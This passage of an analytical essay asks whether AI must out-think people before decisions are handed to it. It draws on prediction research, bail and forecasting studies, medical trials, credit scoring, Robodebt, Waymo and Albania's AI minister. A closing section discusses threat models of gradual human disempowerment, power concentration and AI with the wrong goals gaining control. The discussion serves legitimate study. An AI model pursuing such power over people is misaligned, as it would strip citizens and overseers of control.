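Psychologists began comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

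*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%, while the two did about equally well in the rest.

### How simple the formulas can be

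Many of these formulas were linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a weight and add the results. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the weights hardly matter. Suppose a university has to choose between an applicant with an entrance test score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. The two measures have different scales, so the formula first converts each score into a distance from the average applicant's.

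If applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 75, the first applicant is 1.33 standard deviations above average and the second is 0.40 above. If grades average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the first is 0.80 below average and the second is 0.80 above. A formula with equal weights adds each applicant's two numbers, giving the first 0.53 and the second 1.20, so it picks the second.

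The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared several kinds of formula with human judges. Each figure below is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they matched the outcomes perfectly.

| Outcome and judges | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
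| First-year grades, 80 Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| First-year grades, 41 Oregon graduate students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teachers, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The "model of the judges" is a formula that imitates the judges' past decisions, and it did better than the judges themselves. For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague chose the size of each weight at random and fixed only its direction, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour. Even these formulas beat the judges in every row.

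In a study Dawes describes, 43 loan officers looked at the accounts of 60 firms and tried to predict which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. A rule that used only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

### Why a formula can beat an expert

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each and then rated the disease's overall severity. These ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

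A formula also treats identical cases identically. Being tired, or having just seen an unusually strong applicant, may add random error to a person's judgements. A model of the judge applies the judge's general policy without the random error, which is probably why it does better than the judge.

The exact weights matter little because different weights usually produce similar rankings. Suppose one formula counts grades twice as heavily as test scores and another does the reverse. Even if grades and test scores are unrelated, the two formulas' results correlate at 0.80. So a formula that includes the right measures and counts each in the right direction has most of the accuracy of the best one.

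These results count heavily against premise 1 as a claim about justification, since a ratio of two numbers has no intelligence. A defender could reply that the formulas depend on the intelligence of the people who chose the measures. Dawes would agree, since he writes that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. But a bank needs that expertise only to design the rule, which it can then apply to thousands of firms without consulting a loan officer.

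Accuracy alone did not lead organisations to hand over decisions. In 1979 Dawes knew of only four universities that used a linear model to select applicants, and all four used it only for a first screening. A veterans' hospital tried the formula for psychosis and gave it up because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer. Dawes thinks that experts overrate their own judgement partly because acting on a judgement can make it come true. A waiter who expects a poor tip from a table may serve it badly, and the poor tip then seems to prove him right.

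### Bail decisions in New York

Bail judges have a similar problem, because court records show when they were wrong to release someone but never when they were wrong to refuse bail.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on part of the data to predict who would fail to appear, the risk judges are required to consider under New York law. The program used the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The judges, unlike the program, also saw the defendant.

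The judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court, compared with about 15% of all released defendants. This suggests that the judges missed some very high-risk defendants, but it does not prove that the program would do better overall, because it would also release some people whom the judges had jailed.

To get around the missing outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so both judges see similar people. Fourteen of the lenient judge's 90 fail to appear, as do 11 of the strict judge's 80. The program then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because the records show what all 90 did, researchers can count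 the failures the program would have prevented. If six of those ten failed to appear, eight failures remain among 80 releases, compared with the strict judge's 11. In the real data, the program chose better than the stricter judges.

This comparison can only estimate the effect of jailing more people. To estimate the full gain, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the program could cut failures to appear by 24.8% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail 42.0% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

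The judges may have known something that the records omit, such as how a defendant behaved in court. If they used it well, the people they jailed were more dangerous than their records suggest, and the estimated gain is too large. But Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges' decisions, as Dawes had, and it too did better than the judges. Much of what the judges added to the information in the records was therefore probably random error.

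A judge might care about things other than the risk of flight. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several of these and found that the program could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. They could not check everything a judge might reasonably consider, such as whether a defendant's children have anyone else to look after them. The 24.8% figure also comes from a simulation, and judges in a real court could have ignored the program.

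### Forecasting contests

Forecasts of public events do not have this problem, because the outcomes eventually become known. Contamination is also less of a worry, since nobody can train a model on the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet.

Since 2024, Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared teams of ten professional forecasters with teams of ten bots. It chooses the professionals, whom it calls Pros, from the best forecasters on its site. The bots are programs that usually search the news and then use one or more language models to estimate a probability. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and hides the Pros' forecasts from them. It combines each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a public share offering by mid-March.

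For a question with fixed answers, such as yes or no, the score is

$$S = 100 \, \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the Pros said 80% and the bots said 70%, and the event occurred, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13. Zero is a tie, and a positive score is a win for the bots.

The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence heavily. When the Pros give an event a 90% chance and the bots give it 99%, the bots gain about 10 points if it happens and lose about 230 if it doesn't.

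The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros put at 80%.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | Bots' probability where Pros gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
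| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

In spring 2025, the bots were clearly worse than the Pros. Metaculus calculated that if the bots were as good as the Pros, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 times. A year later, the gap had almost disappeared. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference was far too small to show that either team was better. This does not prove that the teams are equal. In spring 2026, for example, the results from 99 questions were consistent with anything from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4.

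In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots made the team worse. When Wilson combined all 274 bots, they were 12 points behind the Pros.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models with a standard prompt would pass the Pros by mid-2027. The bots caught up sooner than that, but the best ones use much more elaborate software.

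The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that a bot won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other bots came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus's own forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that contest at 15%. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Its win over better-funded rivals makes the result less convincing as a measure of skill, because luck matters a lot in a single contest with a few dozen questions. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

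### Whether anyone beats the market

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from databases of figures such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a price or a crowd's estimate gives the probability of an event.

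The basic score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score so that nobody gains by answering only easy questions.

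In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute acknowledged that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison became less reliable as they aged.

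Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim on this and several other points. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its criticisms are fair. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although earlier trials showed that teams do better than individuals. Many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were also unlike those that governments and firms ask.

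Its most serious criticism is that models could copy the market prices they were shown for each question. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) asked whether any forecaster did better than the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse and none did demonstrably better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close. Each would pass an ordinary statistical test, but in 527 such tests, a few entries will pass by luck.

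Dominus's headline says that entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the calculation used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate. This made the test a little harder than the headline suggests. Even against the older price that forecasters saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

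ForecastBench also ran its own basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9. These models lacked the search tools that the best bots use, so the result is weak evidence about Cassi AI's system. But it shows how much a forecasting score can depend on other people's judgement, since a market price summarises what many traders think.

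Results in sport are similar. *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (The Scientist, 2026) reports that AI agents were ahead of the public but behind the betting odds in an unfinished contest to predict 2026 World Cup results.

One explanation is that nobody can do much better, because too much of the future depends on chance. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted for this reason that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction, calls it a great test case and expects a clear answer within two years. Their prediction has held so far, since the bots have caught up with the best human forecasters but have not clearly passed them.

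Even if they stay right, premise 1 is doubtful. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry that couldn't afford superforecasters for routine questions can afford the AI. If the two are equally accurate, AI will take over most of this work because it is cheaper and faster, without being more intelligent than the superforecasters.

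### Choosing experiments

Unlike forecasters, who answer questions that others have written, researchers must also decide what to find out next. Many people have thought this kind of judgement would stay human for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Each person or model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill made no difference.

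Claude Opus 5.5 used its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. At that ratio, work that took the best expert 100 hours of computing would take the model about 43. The comparison set a high standard for the model, because it used the best result from a pool of 24 experts rather than a typical one. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If so, the best model at the start of that period was only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

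This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that models rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify important results. The tasks may explain the difference. In TasteVal, somebody had already chosen the problem and a way to measure progress, and the model had to find the shortest route. Epoch's staff judged whole pieces of work, including whether they emphasised the right things.

### People and machines together

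*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, machines alone and the two together, as when a machine advises and a person decides. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to decide something. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

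Whether people and machines did better together depended on which was better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine alone 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who know more than the machine about a subject are probably also better at telling when it is wrong.

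An intelligent person can make a good machine's decisions less accurate by overriding some of them. Suppose a machine is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person overrides 20 of its answers and is right in 8 of those cases. Because there are only two possible answers, the machine was right in the other 12. The overrides therefore correct 8 errors and create 12 new ones, so accuracy falls from 85% to 81%.

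This person is better than chance at spotting the machine's errors. The machine made 15 errors in 100 cases, and overriding 20 answers at random would catch only three of them on average, but this person caught eight. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, so these still lowered it. Suppose the person had been sure about only six of the 20 cases and was right in five of those. Overriding only those six would have raised accuracy to 85 + 5 − 1 = 89. The person needs to know when their own judgement is better than the machine's, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

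The calculation counts all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. If the eight corrections caught cancers the machine had missed and the twelve new errors were unnecessary second scans, most patients would want the person to keep overriding the machine.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges who could overrule a risk score did worse than the score when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. An employer who could identify that 10% in advance would have good reason to let them decide.

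### Trials in medicine

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors descriptions of difficult cases and let half of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it could evidently have got better answers from it than they did. But the researchers' case descriptions supplied some of the information that a doctor would normally have to get by questioning and examining the patient.

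*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,298 members of the British public read a medical scenario and said what might be wrong. Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many of those consulting the models left out important details or ignored a correct suggestion. Testing a model on tidy information can therefore greatly overstate how well it would do with real patients.

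Breast screening has had better results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, a program rated the risk in each X-ray. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the program's marks to guide them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with the program detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings, without significantly more false alarms. Radiologists still made every diagnosis, but the program's rating determined how many of them read each X-ray.

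The difference from Goh's trial probably comes from how the work was divided. Doctors in Goh's trial had to decide case by case whether to believe the model, whereas the MASAI researchers settled in advance which tasks the program and the radiologists would do.

Relying on a machine may also weaken the skills of the person who is supposed to check it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the clinics had the AI. This was not a randomised trial, and the two groups of patients may have differed. If the effect is real, though, a doctor who approves a machine's decisions for years may become less able to notice its errors.

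The language models in these trials are now obsolete. Current models would probably do better alone, which would make it harder for a person to improve on their answers by overriding them. Better models may not solve the problem of patients leaving out symptoms, although they could be trained to ask more questions.

### What these studies leave out

In almost all of this research, people had chosen the machine's goal. Kleinberg and colleagues' program could have reduced failures to appear in court by a quarter or the number of people in jail by two-fifths, but New York could not have decided which to prefer from data alone.

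Dawes gives an example of how to keep such choices separate from the facts. In the 1970s Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and their opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and not endanger bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three aims, without being asked which bullet they preferred. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. Using this formula, they found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

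A machine could now do the experts' part and the arithmetic. But equal weights were a political compromise, and they worked because one bullet happened to be better than the old one in every respect. If the safest bullet had also been the least effective, someone would still have had to decide how many injuries to accept for a given gain in officers' safety.

Most of the studies also leave out rare events. Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts, in most weeks, that a certain man will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Experts often cite such cases to justify overriding a machine, and the evidence on overrides suggests that they see exceptions far too often. But real exceptions occur, and an average over thousands of ordinary decisions is weak evidence of whether people or machines handle them better.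 A language model with access to the news may be able to account for such events, which Meehl's formulas could not do.

Forecasting contests can't settle this either. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and about half of ForecastBench's market questions already have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which he supports. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He decided that the question was unlike those on which such systems have been shown to forecast well, and admitted that this conclusion was convenient for him. Even results from 100 similar questions would not help much in judging which forecaster was right, because a 1% chance implies one event and a 2.2% chance about two, and chance could easily produce either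 number whichever forecast was correct.

Some decisions have no right answer that anyone could check. A parole board can find out whether a prisoner it released committed another crime, but not whether ten years was a just sentence, and two judges who knew all the facts could still disagree about that. Dawes recommends a formula with equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome. His example is the lifelong professional fulfilment a university hopes its students will achieve. The formula would at least treat every applicant the same way. But no experiment could show that it chooses better than the admissions committee, because there is no record of correct choices to compare either of them with.

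## Decisions already handed to machines, and what that took

Organisations have often handed decisions to machines without waiting for proof that the machines would decide better. This record is the most direct test of premise 1, that AI will displace human decision-makers only if it is more intelligent than they are. One clear case of a machine that nobody would call intelligent displacing human decision-makers would refute the premise as a general claim. But such a case may be weak evidence about the work of a judge or a minister, so we also need to know what each machine took over, how well it did and why people adopted it.

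### Lending by scorecard

For much of the twentieth century, an American who wanted a loan had to persuade a loan officer, who judged applicants by their papers, reputation and manner. In 1958 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac began selling lenders a scorecard that adds up points for facts about the applicant. The best-known score from their company, now called FICO, runs from 300 to 850. About 35% of it depends on whether the person has paid past debts on time, and about 30% on how much they owe.

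A lender turns the score into a decision by choosing a cut-off. Suppose a loan earns $200 if the borrower repays and loses $2,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even when one borrower in 11 defaults, because the ten repaid loans earn the $2,000 lost on the other. It can approve everyone whose score implies a risk below 9% and refuse the rest without anyone having to read the applications.

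Scorecards are simple formulas, and in studies since Meehl's such formulas have usually done at least as well as experts. Freddie Mac buys mortgages from American lenders. In 2002 Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn reported that its automated system predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters, and that lenders could therefore approve more people. Freddie Mac staff took part in the study, and the company had an interest in the result.

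Besides being accurate, a scorecard program appealed to lenders because it takes seconds, costs almost nothing per applicant and gives identical applicants the same answer. After Congress banned sex discrimination in lending in 1974, lenders also had a reason to want a rule they could show a regulator. Scorecards took over the ordinary cases even though they can't do most of what a loan officer does, such as advising a firm in trouble or assessing an immigrant with no credit history in the country.

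### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, replaced officials with a system that did their job worse. The department that pays welfare benefits already compared recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. Where the two differed, an official could ask the employer for payslips and work out whether the person owed anything. Officials looked into about 20,000 of these differences a year, and Robodebt at its height processed about that many a week.

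The program's main flaw was that it spread annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 by working for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. The tax record shows only the annual total, so the program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which the student earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the student appears to owe A$425 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,525 in all, but actually owes nothing.

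Averaging works for people with steady wages, but people who claim benefits often have irregular work. The department left them to prove the program wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and sent debt notices to many who did not reply. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. A federal judge later found it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

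Ministers adopted Robodebt because they expected it to save more than A$1 billion. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. The people who chose it therefore had evidence against it, but its errors mostly harmed welfare recipients.

If simple division could replace trained officials, it is hard to see why a language model would have to surpass them before doing the same. This holds even if, as a defender of premise 1 might reply, Robodebt was not AI because the program didn't learn or predict anything. The case supports the objection in a different way, as a warning about what happens when a government hands over a decision to a machine that isn't good enough.

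### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis in which software decides when to brake, turn and change lanes. It provides over half a million trips a week, according to a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

Waymo's own analysis found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, compared with Waymo's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury.

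The human figure comes from police reports, which Waymo raised to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the advantage over a sober professional is probably smaller. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) offers some outside support. It analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars.

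However, the human figure excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have had problems. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

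Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. In May seven of its cars had driven between the cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway service, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles to change the software and began returning to freeways in July, according to Freedom Bunker. Cars that share software also share its faults, which is a drawback of the shared learning that Bartlett hoped for from driverless cars. Three Waymos in a row made the same mistake, but when a human driver misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may still read it correctly.

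A Waymo can't do most of the things its passengers can, and its software probably couldn't tell why the police were holding up traffic. It still replaced drivers on city streets because it was reliable there. It was later taken off freeways because it didn't handle construction crews and police reliably enough. Neither decision required comparing its intelligence with a driver's.

### Albania's AI minister

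In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a cabinet member called Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of an actress. Rama said Diella would award all government contracts put out to tender and make the tenders completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government gave no details of how people would supervise the system or prevent anyone from manipulating it.

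Diella's powers seem much smaller. It began as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. The government will not leave tenders exclusively to Diella, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, and the president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for the system. Without a public record of the tenders Diella has assessed, nobody can say whether it assesses them better than officials did.

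Albania appointed Diella for reasons that had little to do with proven ability. The country hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants less corruption in exchange. MIR Online describes Diella as a technological shortcut that lets the government avoid harder reforms. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls it a smokescreen for embezzlement. Even a program that judges bids fairly can choose only among those it receives, and a corrupt official could still write a tender's conditions so that only a friend's firm meets them.

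Diella remains in place. The actress, Anila Bisha, sued for €1 million because, she says, she had agreed to be the face of the website's assistant, not of a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported in March that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella while the case continued. On 25 September 2026 Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)), a more modest aim than awarding every tender. Diella is therefore weak evidence that AI can displace ministers, but it shows that a government may give a machine a high title without first showing that the machine can do anything well.

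### Whether greater intelligence justifies a handover

If premise 1 is about what people ought to do, it means they should hand a decision to a machine only if the machine is more intelligent than they are. The calculator, the scorecard and the driverless taxi count strongly against this, since each needed to be reliable at only one job. A defender can still say that some jobs need many abilities at once. A finance minister, for example, has to understand economics, negotiate with colleagues and notice when a crisis has made last year's plan useless. A machine might need something close to general intelligence to do that job reliably, but its intelligence would matter only because it couldn't do the job reliably without it.

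Greater intelligence isn't enough to give a machine authority over people either. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that someone who knows better than others what they should do therefore has the right to make them do it. A doctor may know what a patient should eat but can't order the patient to eat it. Similarly, a machine that set taxes better than any minister would still need some claim to people's obedience.

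Consent is one possible source of that claim. A Waymo passenger chooses the machine and can call a human driver instead. People who got a Robodebt notice had no such choice. Cyclists who share the road with a Waymo don't have one either, which is one reason the state decides where Waymo's cars may drive.

Voters also control ministers partly through the ministers' fear of losing office. Rama told the New York Times in January that technology has no friends, takes no coffee and does not fear reprisals, according to Ta Nea. The first two are good qualities in someone who awards contracts, but the third is more troubling because it weakens that control. If Diella chose badly, Albanians could punish only the people behind it, and only if they knew who those people were and what they had decided.

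A serious reply to this comes from the political philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions, and that an incompetent government violates this right even if they elected it. Bad decisions about war or medicine kill people who never agreed to them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, refusing to hand over control to AI that reliably pursues what people want could be a grave mistake.

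Brennan and Estlund are partly answering different questions. A parliament has a strong reason to delegate decisions to a far more competent machine, but it can keep the power to take them back. This gives people most of the benefit without making the machine their ruler, but it works only as long as the parliament can actually take the decisions back. Officials who have not set a tax rate for 30 years may no longer know how, and a parliament that is unhappy with the machine might find nobody else who can do it.

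### Cost, speed and rivalry

On the competitive reading, organisations that let machines decide will beat the rest only if the machines are more intelligent than people. A little arithmetic shows why this is wrong. What a decision costs the organisation that makes it is roughly

$$C = w + eL$$

where $w$ is the cost of making the decision, $e$ is the chance of an error and $L$ is what an error costs the organisation. Suppose a loan officer costs $50 per application and makes a mistake in 4% of cases, while a program costs $1 and makes a mistake in 6%. If each mistake costs the bank $1,000, the officer's decisions cost $50 + $40 = $90 each and the program's cost $1 + $60 = $61. The bank saves money with the program, even though it makes half as many mistakes again.

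The officer is cheaper only if a mistake costs more than $2,450. This may explain why machines tend to take over small, frequent decisions first. It also helps to explain Robodebt, because $L$ includes only the costs that fall on the organisation. A false debt cost the student far more than it cost the department, at least until the courts became involved.

Speed can matter more than cost or accuracy. As Bartlett points out, people have given up control of stock trading partly because human thinking is too slow for it. Once some traders use machines that react in a fraction of a second, a person who competes with them on speed will lose even with better judgement. Firms that would have preferred to keep people in charge then adopt the machines too, in order to compete.

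So the competitive reading is false for many ordinary decisions. It is more plausible for decisions where errors are very expensive and the organisation itself bears the cost. A company rarely has to decide whether to buy a rival, and it can afford a good human adviser when it does. A machine would have to be at least as good as people before competition pushed companies to rely on it for that kind of decision.

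### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think that the same pressures could eventually take most important decisions away from people, without any machine seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine people's influence over the economy, culture and the state.

They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and their willingness to serve as soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even between elections. If machines do the work and the fighting, that reason weakens.

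Losses in one area could then make losses in another more likely. People who no longer earn wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. If machines also produce most of what people read and watch, those machines influence what voters ask for. A government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies than to voters. None of these steps requires a malicious machine or a sudden jump in ability, and at each step the people who hand over a decision may gain from it.

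This scenario is only partly a counterexample to premise 1. Its early stages need only cheap, adequate machines, but its later stages assume something close to what premise 1 requires, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become more capable than human experts in many connected fields.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to this argument because people may stop earning wages but will still own companies, land and computers. If machines do all the work, the income goes to those owners, and governments could tax anything the machines earned for themselves. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. The essay therefore predicts that power will concentrate in a small group. Its guess is that everyone losing power while AI remains technically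 under control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

The estimate comes from notes that the essay describes as very rough. But the point about ownership is good, and Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why owners would lose control of what they own. The essay suggests one way this might happen. In this scenario, about 20 companies and several rival blocs build AI, and whoever deploys it fastest gains, even if its aims differ slightly from those of its users. People who profit from such systems come to believe that the difference doesn't matter, while those who hold back lose wealth and influence. For most people, it might make little difference whether machines or billionaires gained power, because a citizen whose vote no longer affects anything has lost power either way.

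The other main criticism is that the scenario leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that in the scenario each loss of control only leads to more, and nobody organises to stop it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Many trends in history have reversed because people noticed them and objected.

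Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it can do. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could cause serious conflict before any AI could take over. That belief could also speed up the displacement of human decision-makers, if governments appoint machines like Diella because of what the public thinks machines can do. In either case, the outcome might not depend on how intelligent the machines are.

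The handovers so far partly support both sides. California stopped Waymo's freeway service within a week of the November incidents, helped by a video with more than 3.3 million views. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people but lasted more than three years, because each of them saw only a letter about their own debt. Resistance seems to work best against failures that anyone can see. Gradual disempowerment would consist mostly of less visible failures, such as a rejected application or a policy that serves voters a little less well than the last one, so Jedlička may be expecting too much from resistance.

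### Taking power by force

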